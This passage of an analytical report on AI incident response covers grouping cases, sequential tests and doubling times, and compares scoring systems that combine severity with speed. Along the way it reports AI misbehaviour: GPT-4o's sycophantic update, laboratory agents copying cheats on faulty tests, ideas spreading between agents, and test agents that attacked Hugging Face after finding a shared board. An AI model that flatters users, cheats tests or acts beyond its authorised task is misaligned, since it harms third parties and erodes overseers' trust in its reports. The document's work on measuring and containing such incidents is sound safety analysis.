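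The criteria for level 4 also rely on tangible outcomes such as deaths and financial losses. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity can't be measured in those terms, so the rating can stay the same even as the number of victims grows. The tracker's newer category for psychological harm helps only if raters agree on how much distress amounts to level 4.

Privacy is a partial exception, since level 4 begins when an incident involves more than 1 million people's data. Grok's 3 million images might have reached level 4 if they showed more than a million different people. The number of images isn't enough to tell, because users may have made many of the same person.

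Gomez and colleagues give two conflicting explanations of why the two cases still qualified for escalation. In one passage they write that grouping the deepfakes brought them up to the severity threshold. In another they write that neither case reached level 4 and that cross-border spread triggered escalation. Only the second explanation fits the level 3 ratings. If it is correct, the same harm within one country might not have been escalated.

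One fix is to treat level 3 in three categories as equivalent to level 4. This works better when the harms are distinct, as when one fault costs some customers their savings and exposes other customers' medical records, than when a single harm fits several categories. One fake nude image, for example, can count as toxic content, a privacy breach and a rights violation, so the same injury would be counted three times. A rater could therefore record who suffered what, and count another category only if it adds new victims or a different kind of loss.

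### Testing reports as they arrive

A grouping rule helps only after somebody suspects a common cause. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, present a statistical method for finding a pattern in individual reports about one system. They developed it partly for AI governance but tested it on vaccine and mortgage data, not on AI incidents.

One method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If a group makes up 10% of users but 30% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of three. An analyst chooses a threshold, β, and flags a group once there is strong evidence that its over-representation exceeds β.

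The analyst wants to check after every report, but repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm increasingly likely, because each check could produce a positive result by chance. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the probability of ever wrongly flagging a group, however many reports arrive.

One test works like a series of bets. For each group, a gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group is over-represented by exactly β. If its true over-representation is β or less, the gambler can't expect to gain, and has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning the $1 into $290. With 29 groups, the chance that any group's stake wrongly reaches $290 is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. Dividing the permitted error among the groups is called a Bonferroni correction.

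In principle, the same test could detect a faulty update. At noon the 40 updated shops are 2% of the supplier's 2,000 customers. If all the shops are equally busy and β is 2, each complaint from an updated shop can multiply the gambler's money by up to 1.96, and each complaint from elsewhere can reduce it by up to 4%. The gambler stakes nothing on the first complaint. If the first ten complaints all come from updated shops, the money passes $290 on the tenth. That takes about six and a half hours if one victim in ten complains.

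The updated shops' share of all customers more than doubles while the ten complaints arrive, so the analyst would have to keep revising the comparison. A more serious problem is that the test detects only unequal harm. Once every shop runs the update, it would miss an incident that poisoned customers everywhere at the same rate.

Dai and colleagues first applied their method to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the reports in order and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Men aged 18 to 29 are now known to have a raised risk. Three versions of the test flagged this group after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and β. The betting version needed 61 to 80 reports, so it would have flagged the group between 23 March and 5 April 2021. The conditions favoured the method, because the analysts already knew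 from earlier case studies to look for myocarditis.

The mortgage trial was harder. Dai and colleagues simulated complaints from people whom three large US lenders had refused a loan in 2019, and checked 115 groups for unusually many refusals among financially healthy applicants. With β at 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained. With β at 1.8, it took 4,629 to about 16,400. Under one pattern of complaints, another version raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 runs.

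A statistically sound alarm shows only that a group is over-represented among reports. The group may suffer more harm, or it may report harm more readily. Analysts can allow for this if they can put an upper bound on the difference in reporting rates. For example, if a group files at most 25% more reports per harm than average and the test flags it at β = 1.75, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Such a bound is hard to justify for ChatGPT, because someone in a manic episode may not recognise the conversation as harmful, let alone report it.

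### Grouping too broadly or too narrowly

A cluster that is too broad produces a permanent alarm. If an assessor groups every harm from AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), another case will always appear within 90 days, so the cluster never closes. Its total harm keeps rising, and a new and dangerous fault gets lost among thousands of older cases.

A cluster that is too narrow hides the pattern. If the appliance supplier grouped complaints only by exact model version, minor daily updates would start a new cluster each day, even if the bleach advice continued. Grouping the Grok images by user would have produced thousands of small misuse cases and made banning users one at a time look like the right response.

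For responders, one practical test is whether a single action could contain all the cases. It made sense to treat the Grok images together because blocking one type of edit addressed them, whoever had requested them. Excessive agreement in every company's chatbot doesn't pass this test, because no single action could stop it. Grouping such cases gives an on-call engineer no change to roll back, but it may still help a regulator decide what to research or require.

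Speed also changes how much harm each of the two errors does. An assessor who wrongly groups a few cases can separate them the next day, as long as the original records remain intact. But if reach doubles every six hours, it grows sixteenfold during a day in which a shared cause goes unnoticed. There is therefore a good case for grouping cases in a fast-spreading incident early, on limited evidence, and setting a date by which somebody must confirm or dissolve the cluster.

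### Standing conditions

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for continuing, low-severity harm across a large population, with no clear start to investigate or end to wait for. They include psychological harm from chatbots in this category, citing Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models as well as the ChatGPT figures. The analysis found severe potential for disempowerment, such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, and mild forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Like the ChatGPT figures, these describe potential rather than confirmed harm.

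Rules for discrete events don't work when harm is continuous. A related case has always occurred within the last 30 days, so a time window can't separate one incident from the next. The harm also crosses borders every day from the first. If an authority escalates on that basis, the alarm never stops and responders learn to ignore it, but if the authority exempts the ongoing harm, nobody receives an alert when it gets worse.

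Gomez and colleagues would instead escalate when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes abnormally, which requires monitoring against an agreed tolerance. Gomez and Machado include non-consensual deepfakes among these standing harms. That fits the background level on other websites better than the surge on X, which had a recognisable start and a specific remedy. Grok's hourly output was about 85 times the average of the other leading sites. A responder could identify that as an acute incident without first deciding how many deepfakes are tolerable.

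The ChatGPT figures are harder to use in this way. If weekly users rose from 800 million to 1 billion and the rate stayed at 0.07%, another 140,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but an alarm based on the rate would not go off. The rate also describes the users' condition, not the model's behaviour. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, which could reduce harm without changing the 0.07%. A new detection method could also suddenly change the figure without any change in users' health, so an investigator has to rule that out before treating a jump as an emergency.

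## How to measure the speed of spread

After an assessor groups the cases that share a cause, a responder can count them at two or more times and calculate how fast the count is growing. The standard formulas come from epidemiology and work for some AI incidents but give misleading results for others, depending on how the harm spreads from one deployment to the next.

### Growth rate and doubling time

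In exponential growth, a count rises by the same percentage every hour:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(r × t)

Here N(t) is the number of affected deployments or people after t hours, N₀ is the number at the start, r is the growth rate per hour, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The doubling time, T₂, follows from the growth rate:

T₂ = ln(2) / r, or about 0.693 / r

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Two counts are enough to estimate the growth rate. *Exploring COVID-19 Daily Records of Diagnosed Cases and Fatalities* divides the difference between the logarithms of the two counts by the time between them. In the coffee-machine case, 40 shops ran the update at noon and 160 at midnight. The growth rate is therefore (ln 160 − ln 40) / 12, or 0.116 per hour, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.116, or 6 hours.

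Estimates of doubling time are unreliable when counts are small. If a supplier has four complaints at noon and eight at six o'clock, the doubling time looks like six hours, but if one of the eight had arrived after six, it would look like 7.4 hours. Using more than two counts makes the estimate more reliable. *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt*, which uses Italian COVID-19 data, fits a straight line to the logarithms of several consecutive counts. If the points curve away from the line, growth isn't exponential, and no single doubling time describes it.

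### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. R applies only to contagion, because in common-cause spread no case causes another.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapted the number to AI agents. In its simplest form, their formula is

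R = d × q

where d is the number of other agents to which an affected agent passes its work before it recovers or somebody isolates it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the fault. Suppose a coding agent passes its work to five others and each has a 30% chance of copying its mistake. R is then 1.5, and the mistake spreads. If the operator isolates affected agents in half the time, d falls to 2.5 and R to 0.75. One initial case then leads to an average of four cases in total, counting itself, since the expected total is 1 / (1 − R).

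In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. If an affected agent has a chance p of affecting each agent it meets, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others. If p is 20%, that means more than five others. They consider the risk real but currently limited, partly because a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

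Both formulas were made for AI, but neither gives a value of R for a working product. A test can measure how readily an agent adopts a fault, which gives a rough estimate of q. The rest of the formula depends on how often agents read one another's work in a given deployment and how quickly someone intervenes. Wu and colleagues therefore treat R as something to estimate separately for each deployment.

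R also contains no time. If each case causes two more, the count could double every ten minutes or every month. To connect R with speed, a responder needs the generation interval, the time between one case and the cases it causes. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives the relation when all generation intervals have the same length T:

R = e^(r × T)

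*Exploring COVID-19 Daily Records* uses a different approximation, R = 1 + D × ln(2) / T₂, where D is the average time for which a case can infect others. If the doubling time is six hours and T and D are both 12 hours, the first formula gives an R of 4 and the second gives 2.4. On the first day of an AI incident, probably nobody will know which assumption is more accurate. The doubling time doesn't depend on either assumption, so it is safer to report first.

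### Where growth slows

Contagion can't stay exponential, because the fault eventually runs out of unaffected agents. The usual description is the SIR model, named after its three groups: susceptible, infectious and recovered. The share of the population that is infectious, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = (R₀ / D) × S × I − I / D

where S is the share still susceptible and R₀ is the reproduction number when everybody is susceptible. The first term is new cases and the second is recoveries. Because new cases depend on S, the reproduction number at any moment is R₀ × S. If R₀ is 2, the number of active cases stops rising once half the population is no longer susceptible.

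The table shows a hypothetical fault that spreads from agent to agent in a group of 2,000. It starts with 40 affected agents, the number affected initially doubles about every six hours, and no agent recovers.

| Hours after noon | Affected, if growth stayed exponential | Affected, with only 2,000 agents | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 6 hours |
| 12 | 160 | 151 | 6.5 hours |
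| 24 | 640 | 492 | 8 hours |
| 36 | 2,560 | 1,133 | 14 hours |
| 48 | 10,240 | 1,679 | 37 hours |

For the first 12 hours, the limit has little effect. After two days, the doubling time has grown to 37 hours, even though nobody has contained anything. A responder who saw only the doubling time might conclude that the countermeasures were working. Recording the number of unaffected agents next to it would help prevent this mistake.

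Growth can also speed up after a slow start. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent's chance of adopting a belief follows an S-shaped curve, in which the first few exposures have little effect and further ones have much more. An R estimated from the first few contacts would then be too low. In the same experiments, an established belief was harder to remove than to prevent, so stopping new exposures may not reverse the spread.

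### Rollouts and the GPT-4o update

In common-cause spread, reach follows the supplier's release schedule, so the SIR model does not apply. Reach may rise in steps, jump to everybody at once or stay level for days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of a well-known incident. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

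OpenAI's account does not give the number of people affected. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. That figure is an upper limit on reach during the incident and a poor measure of harm, since many of those people will have asked for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula and received an ordinary answer.

A doubling time is useless for this release. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users beforehand. If that group was 1% of all users (OpenAI does not give the size), going from 1% to 100% in a day takes 6.6 doublings of 3.6 hours each. Extrapolating from that rate on Saturday morning would have predicted further rapid growth, although the update had already reached everyone.

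OpenAI also rolled back the update in steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites chief executive Sam Altman, who said on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. A team that tested only free accounts that morning would have wrongly concluded that the incident was over.

For a rollout, a responder needs three facts from the supplier: the share of deployments running the faulty version, the time and size of the next release step, and the largest number of deployments the release could reach. Suppose the coffee-machine supplier had installed its update in 40 shops by noon and scheduled the other 1,960 for six o'clock. Every count that afternoon would be 40, so growth would appear to be zero. At six, the harm would jump from 10 sick days an hour to 500. Counting cases could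 not have warned the responder of this jump, but anyone with access to the schedule could have cancelled the second batch.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although these agents were not customer deployments, the case is unusually useful for measuring speed because outside investigators counted them.

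METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first message to the evening of 8 July (UTC) in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The doubling times in the table are calculated from METR's counts.

| Time after the first message | Agents that had taken part | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
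| 3 hours | 53 | 31 minutes |
| 6 hours | 76 | 5.8 hours |
| About 5 days (end of 13 July) | About 1,200 | About 29 hours |

The number of agents grew from 50 to 1,200, or about 4.6 doublings, in the 118 hours between the second row and the last, which averages about 26 hours per doubling. But activity peaked on 11 July, and many agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. If nearly all 1,200 had joined by then, the average falls to about 16 hours. The doubling time for this incident can be anything from half an hour to more than a day depending on the period measured, so it means little without the start and end dates of the measurement.

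Part of the growth reflected OpenAI's launch schedule rather than contagion, because the company launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may have been easy to persuade, or may have needed no persuading. It is therefore still unclear how strong the spread from agent to agent was.

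One way to separate contagion from the effect of launching more agents is to divide the number of agents that joined each hour by the number that were running but had not yet joined. If OpenAI doubled the number of running agents and twice as many joined, the launch would explain the increase. If each running agent became more likely to join as the board filled up, that would point to contagion. Tens of thousands of agents were running at the time, but nobody knows how many were susceptible, so it is also hard to tell whether growth slowed because few susceptible agents were left.

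The 1,200 is a cumulative total, which cannot fall, but reach dropped sharply on 12 July when many agents stopped. A chart of the cumulative total would have stayed flat at its highest level whether or not the agents were still active.

METR reconstructed the times of individual actions and checked its method against 20 exact times. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. The counts are good enough to show that growth started fast and then slowed. The half-hour doubling time is less reliable because it is based on a single three-hour window.

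### Cheating among agents in the laboratory

No new batches of agents joined Vaid's laboratory networks, so new arrivals could not distort the count. The network experiment was one of 17 that Vaid preregistered, meaning that Vaid wrote down the design and planned analysis of each before running it. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents from six models.

Each network of 256 agents contained one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 agents whose behaviour was free to vary. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. That is 1.4 doublings in three rounds, or roughly one every two rounds. In a real company, the time two rounds take would depend on how often agents read one another's work. It would be 20 minutes if they did so every ten minutes, or two days if they did so once a day.

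The main evidence for contagion is the gap described earlier between agents with a cheating neighbour (44% cheated) and the rest (2%), but it doesn't show that neighbours caused all the cheating. In the first round, 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it can't have directly caused every cheat. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and ran another experiment to find out why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none did when the shared record was empty. The faulty test was itself a shared cause of cheating, so counting every cheat as a transmission would overestimate R.

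Vaid's experiments with small teams isolate the effect of exposure better, because they varied what the agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a team's record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 17% to 58% in a second and from 9% to 86% in a third. Because the effect differs this much between models, a company could change the speed of contagion among its agents by switching models, even if the agents kept the same contacts.

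The layout of the network may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In Vaid's experiment, cheating reached 34% of agents when they were linked at random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another, though the experiment had little power to detect this difference. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation* instead found that beliefs spread further in clustered networks. Both results could be right, because random links carry a fault quickly to new parts of the network if one exposure is enough, while tight clusters provide repeated exposure if an agent needs it.

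The cheating stopped when the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Restarting agents between tasks might therefore shorten the time each one can affect others, although Vaid did not test this as a way to contain an outbreak.

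The study shows that contagion can happen, but not how often it will happen in deployed products. It gives no doubling time in hours, and because it involved no customers, it can't show how much harm an outbreak would do before somebody noticed.

### Four clocks

The speed of an incident can refer to four different times: from its start to the first harm, from its start to detection, from detection to containment, and its doubling time. Doubling time describes the spread, while the times to detection and containment mostly reflect how quickly people noticed and responded.

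The table uses OpenAI's dates for both incidents, except for the day Hugging Face locked the agents out in the second, which comes from METR. The other dates for the second incident come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Clock | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Start to harm | No date for the first harm | 3 days (8 to 11 July) |
| Start to detection | About 3 days (24 to 27 April) | 11 days at OpenAI (8 to 19 July), 5 at most at Hugging Face |
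| Detection to containment | Hours to the first fix, about 2 days to full rollback | OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of its alert |
| Doubling time | Not meaningful | 16 to 26 hours on average, after the first 50 agents |

The two companies' timelines differ because each saw a different part of the incident. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know they were its own.

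The time to detection also depends on the start date. OpenAI dates the first entry on an earlier message board to 12 May, and counting from then would give 68 days instead of 11. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what it meant. A useful record therefore has two detection times, one for the first person who saw a sign and one for the first person who recognised an incident and could act on it.

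The doubling time determines how much the delays cost. While growth is exponential, reach multiplies between the start and containment by

2^((time to detection + time from detection to containment) / T₂)

If the coffee-machine supplier takes 12 hours from noon to notice the problem and another six to roll back the update, its reach grows by a factor of 2^(18/6), or eight, from 40 shops to 320. Customers lose about 600 days to illness if the rate per shop stays the same. With a three-hour doubling time, the same response comes too late to spare any shop. The update reaches all 2,000 an hour before the rollback, and customers lose about 2,700 days. Detecting the problem an hour sooner reduces the loss here as much as rolling back an hour faster.

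Victims' reports give early warning of a fault only if harm comes soon after the fault starts. Chlorine gas makes people cough within minutes, but a customer promised a warranty that doesn't exist loses no money until the machine breaks. If harm takes 24 hours to appear and the fault's reach doubles every six hours, the fault will be in 16 times as many places by the time the first person is harmed. If a team finds it before then, for instance by reading sampled conversations, the fault is still a hazard and not yet an incident.

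### Late reports and surges of reports

All these measurements depend on reports, which arrive late. Epidemiologists have studied the resulting errors closely, and the methods below are borrowed from them.

Suppose that coffee-machine poisonings double every six hours. A quarter of the victims report within the same six-hour block, half do so in the next block and the rest in the one after. At the end of the fourth block, the supplier sorts its reports by when each person fell ill:

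| Six-hour block | People who fell ill | Share reported so far | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 3 | 160 | 75% | 120 |
| 4 | 320 | 25% | 80 |

The outbreak has doubled in every block, but the reports seem to show that it has peaked and begun to decline. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* warns that a simple growth estimate from such data probably understates how serious an outbreak is. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* reports that growth rates from raw and corrected data agreed for older dates but diverged significantly in the last few weeks.

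The simplest remedy in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* is to drop the most recent dates or mark them as unreliable. In the example, that leaves counts of 40 and 80, which give the right doubling time, but the latest usable figure is 12 hours old. Another remedy is nowcasting, which estimates the current total from past delays. If a quarter of victims usually report within six hours, 80 reports imply 320 cases.

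Sorting the reports by when they arrived gives a rough check. The four blocks then contain 10, 40, 90 and 180 reports, and the number exactly doubles in the last step. As long as the pattern of delay stays the same, reports eventually grow at the same rate as cases. The supplier can then estimate the speed of spread from arrival times, even though its total is still too low.

A surge of reports causes the opposite error. Suppose that 100 customers fall ill every day, with no growth at all, and 5% of them complain. After a news story, 40% complain. Daily complaints rise from 5 to 40, which looks like three doublings in a day, or a doubling time of eight hours. People who fell ill the previous week may complain as well and make the jump even larger. (Incident databases have a related problem, which a later section covers.)

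Nowcasting can overstate a surge when victims start reporting sooner. If a news story leads three-quarters of victims to report within six hours, 320 cases produce 240 early reports. A team that still assumes only a quarter report that quickly will estimate 960 cases. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring changes in reporting delay can severely bias the estimates, and that the delay varied with the day of the week.

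If the supplier asks each person when the harm happened, it can count old cases on their proper dates instead of as part of a new surge. But the dates don't show whether a larger share of recent victims are complaining. To check that, the supplier needs a measure that doesn't depend on complaints. It could sample 1,000 conversations about cleaning from its logs every six hours and count how many contain the bleach advice. If that share and the total number of cleaning conversations stay level while complaints multiply, the news story is probably prompting more people to complain, and the bleach advice is probably not spreading.

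## Scores that combine severity with speed

Responders may have both a severity rating and a doubling time for each incident, but they still have to rank incidents in a single queue. A scoring system can use severity and speed together in four main ways. It can make speed one term in a weighted sum, multiply severity by speed, report speed beside severity, or use speed to forecast how much harm the incident will do before someone contains it.

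Two hypothetical incidents show how much the choice matters. Incident A has caused 1,000 units of harm (dollars or sick days, for example) in each of 20 deployments, and its reach doubles every 30 days. Incident B has caused 10 units in each of 200 deployments, but its reach doubles every six hours. Each deployment suffers its harm once, when the incident reaches it, and containing either incident takes 48 hours.

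| Design | Formula | Which incident ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁ × S + w₂ × V | Depends on the ratings and weights |
| Multiplier | h × N / T₂ | B |
| Side by side | S and V, not combined | Neither, without a further rule |
| Forecast harm | h × N × 2^(t / T₂) | B |

Here S and V are ratings of severity and speed, w₁ and w₂ are weights, h is the harm per deployment, N is the number of deployments affected now, T₂ is the doubling time and t is the time until containment.

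### Risk velocity

Enterprise risk managers, who rank the threats to a whole company, were scoring speed well before AI incidents became a concern. They traditionally multiply a risk's likelihood by its impact. In 2007 the consultancy Deloitte published research proposing velocity as a third factor. In its example, two risks are both likely and damaging, but one is expected in 18 months and the other in two months, so the nearer one gets priority. *Effective project risk management using the concept of risk velocity* (Osundahunsi, 2012) reports that 70% of finance executives in Deloitte's survey agreed that velocity was a core consideration, but only 11% had added it to their risk assessments.

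Deloitte staff later included the idea in *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), guidance for COSO, a body that US accounting and auditing associations sponsor. The guidance defines "speed of onset (or velocity)" as the time between an event and its first effects on the company. Its scale runs from 1, for effects that take a year or more, to 5, for effects that come at once with little or no warning. Internal Auditor's *The Velocity of Risk* later called velocity the third dimension of risk.

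In these scales, velocity measures how soon harm starts, not how fast it spreads. In the coffee-machine example from earlier sections, the update's bleach advice hurts people within minutes, so it would get the top velocity rating whether the supplier updated one shop a week or all 2,000 at once. The update's made-up warranty would get a low rating because its harm comes later, even though both faults reach new shops at the same speed.

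The time bands are also too wide for most AI incidents. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* gives its highest velocity rating to any risk whose effects arrive within three months, so delays of six hours and 30 days score the same. A team that borrows a velocity scale for AI therefore has to change both the quantity it measures and its time bands.

### Speed in a weighted sum

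PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)* is a security vendor's design made for AI. It combines five metrics, each rated from 0 to 10:

Score = 0.25 × criticality + 0.20 × propagation + 0.15 × exploitability + 0.15 × supply chain + 0.25 × business impact

Raters judge propagation by how easily a problem spreads across models, agents and integrations, rather than by its observed growth. The company applies the index to every incident in its tracker, but its description of the index includes no test of whether higher scores go with greater harm.

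With a weight of 20%, propagation can change the total by two points at most, even though an incident can keep growing exponentially until it runs out of deployments. If incident A rates 6 on the other four metrics and 1 on propagation, while incident B rates 3 on those four and 10 on propagation, A scores 5.0 and B scores 4.4. If B's doubling time fell from six hours to six minutes, its score would stay at 4.4, because its propagation rating is already at the maximum.

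Raising the weight on propagation can rank harmless faults above harmful ones, because adding the ratings gives credit for speed even when there is no harm to spread. B overtakes A once propagation counts for more than 25% of the score. But at 25%, a harmless fault that spreads as fast as possible scores 2.5, while a fault that rates 3 on everything else and doesn't spread at all scores 2.25.

Comsure's *A 3D perspective on modern risk prioritisation*, a consultancy web page, proposes scoring general business risks by multiplying impact by probability and then adding velocity. If all three are rated from 1 to 5, velocity adds at most 5 points to a product of up to 25.

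The US government's National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) also uses a weighted average but leaves speed out. An assessor multiplies the score in each of eight categories by a weight and adds the results to get a total from 0 to 100. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* lists the categories as functional impact, observed activity, the location of that activity, the type of actor, information impact, recoverability, dependency between sectors, and potential impact. Each total corresponds to a priority level. The top level, Emergency, covers an "imminent threat" to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, according to the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An assessor could take speed into account when scoring potential impact, but the categories don't require it.

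US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* recommends that organisations tailor the scoring system's options and values, and notes that the demo's weights are not the government's own. An AI team could add speed as a ninth category, but that category would again have a maximum score.

### Speed as a multiplier

Osundahunsi's formula for project risks divides the usual risk score by the number of days until impact:

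Urgency = (probability × impact) / days to impact

A risk that scores 72 and is 30 days away has an urgency of 2.4, and so does one that scores 36 and is 15 days away. If the impact is zero, the urgency is zero, so a harmless fault can't rank highly just because it will arrive soon. But a very short time can outweigh a large difference in score. A trivial risk that scores 2 and is one day away has an urgency of 2.0, which ranks it above a risk that scores 72 and is 40 days away, at 1.8.

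The formula has a clearer meaning for AI incidents if a responder replaces the ratings with measured harm and the days to impact with the doubling time. Multiplying the harm so far by 0.693 and dividing by the doubling time gives how fast harm is growing at that moment, which is urgency as defined at the start. For A, that is 20,000 × 0.693 / 720 hours, or about 19 units an hour. For B, it is 2,000 × 0.693 / 6 hours, or about 231 units an hour.

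B's harm is growing 12 times as fast as A's now, but if nothing limits it, B will add more than 500 times as much harm as A over the next 48 hours. This kind of multiplier describes only the present hour, so it suits decisions about the next hour better than decisions about the next two days.

### Speed beside severity

Some designs keep severity and speed apart. Curtis and Carey plot each risk as a dot on a chart of impact against likelihood and use the dot's size to show speed of onset. Managers rank the risks by position, then review the order with speed in mind. Everybody can see which risks are fast, but two managers may adjust the order differently.

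Software security has a more formal version, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS 4.0, 2023), which scores software weaknesses from 0 to 10. An analyst can also record whether a weakness is "Automatable", meaning that attackers can reliably automate four steps across many targets: finding them, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the weakness. A weakness that a self-spreading worm could use is Automatable. But Automatable is a supplemental metric and has no effect on the score, as *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, also stresses. A weakness that a worm could exploit can therefore have the same score as one that requires an attacker to work on each target by hand. Each organisation decides how much the difference matters.

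The same answer can change the outcome in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a score. CERT/CC's *Automatable (CVSS)* explains that the CVSS and SSVC versions of the question are meant to be interchangeable. In the US government's tree (CISA, 2022), an analyst answers four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the weakness, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how badly it could affect essential functions and public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, in increasing order of urgency: Track (fix on the normal schedule), Track* (watch more closely), Attend (fix sooner), and Act (fix as soon as possible).

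Changing the automation answer from no to yes raises the decision in 8 of the 18 combinations of the other answers:

| Evidence of exploitation | Combinations | Decisions that "yes" raises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| A public method exists | 6 | 1 |
| Attackers are using it | 6 | 5 |

In the sixth case under active exploitation, the decision is already Act. Speed therefore matters most when attacks are under way. When they are not, speed changes the decision only if the possible effect on essential functions or well-being is high. A weighted sum can't represent this, because a given speed rating adds the same number of points regardless of the other answers.

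Both systems come from cybersecurity and rate weaknesses before or during attacks. Such weaknesses are closer to hazards than to incidents. The systems would fit repeated misuse best. If a prompt defeats a chatbot's safeguards, for example, an analyst could ask whether one person with a script can use it on thousands of accounts. A faulty update has no attacker, so the analyst would have to ask about the release schedule instead. SSVC also has no "unknown" answer. CISA tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption based on past events, but many AI teams won't have a reliable record of those.

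US public health officials keep severity and transmissibility separate when they assess influenza pandemics. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) plots how readily a virus spreads against how ill it makes people. Early in a pandemic, each dimension has two levels, which gives four quadrants. When better data are available, the framework uses five levels of transmissibility and seven of clinical severity. The 2009 pandemic gets 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity, while the 1918 pandemic is in the top right corner of the chart.

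Severity and speed are worth scoring separately because the quadrants need different responses. For a mild virus that spreads widely, Reed and colleagues suggest reducing transmission and preparing for absences from schools and workplaces. If the illness is severe, officials may also try to give early treatment to everyone who is ill. CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* describes how the US health agency uses the two factors to decide which actions to recommend. For AI, a single score would hide the difference between a mild but fast fault, which might need only an immediate rollback, and a severe but slow one, which might need a search for victims.

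The pandemic chart's transmissibility axis uses reproduction numbers and the share of people infected, which describe how far a virus will spread more than how quickly. A version for fast AI incidents would need doubling time on that axis, with the number of deployments still at risk noted beside it.

### Forecast harm at containment

The fourth design estimates the harm that an incident will have caused when containment takes effect:

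Forecast harm = h × N × 2^(t / T₂)

In 48 hours, B doubles eight times, so its forecast is 10 × 200 × 2⁸, or 512,000 units. A completes only a fifteenth of a doubling, so its forecast is 1,000 × 20 × 2^(2/30), or about 21,000. A has caused ten times as much harm as B so far (20,000 units to 2,000), but B's forecast harm is about 24 times A's.

The ranking depends on how long containment takes. B's total overtakes A's after about 20 hours. If a team contained both incidents within 12 hours, A would have done more total harm, although B grew faster throughout.

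This design closely resembles part of the pandemic framework. Reed and colleagues show the expected number of US deaths for each combination of the share of people infected and the share of cases that are fatal. Their 2009 estimates of 20% and 0.02%, applied to the 2010 US population of about 309 million, give roughly 12,000 deaths. Their calculation assumes the final share infected is known, but someone responding to an AI incident has to project it from a doubling time. The forecast comes from the pandemic framework, and PointGuard AI's score for AI incidents does not use it.

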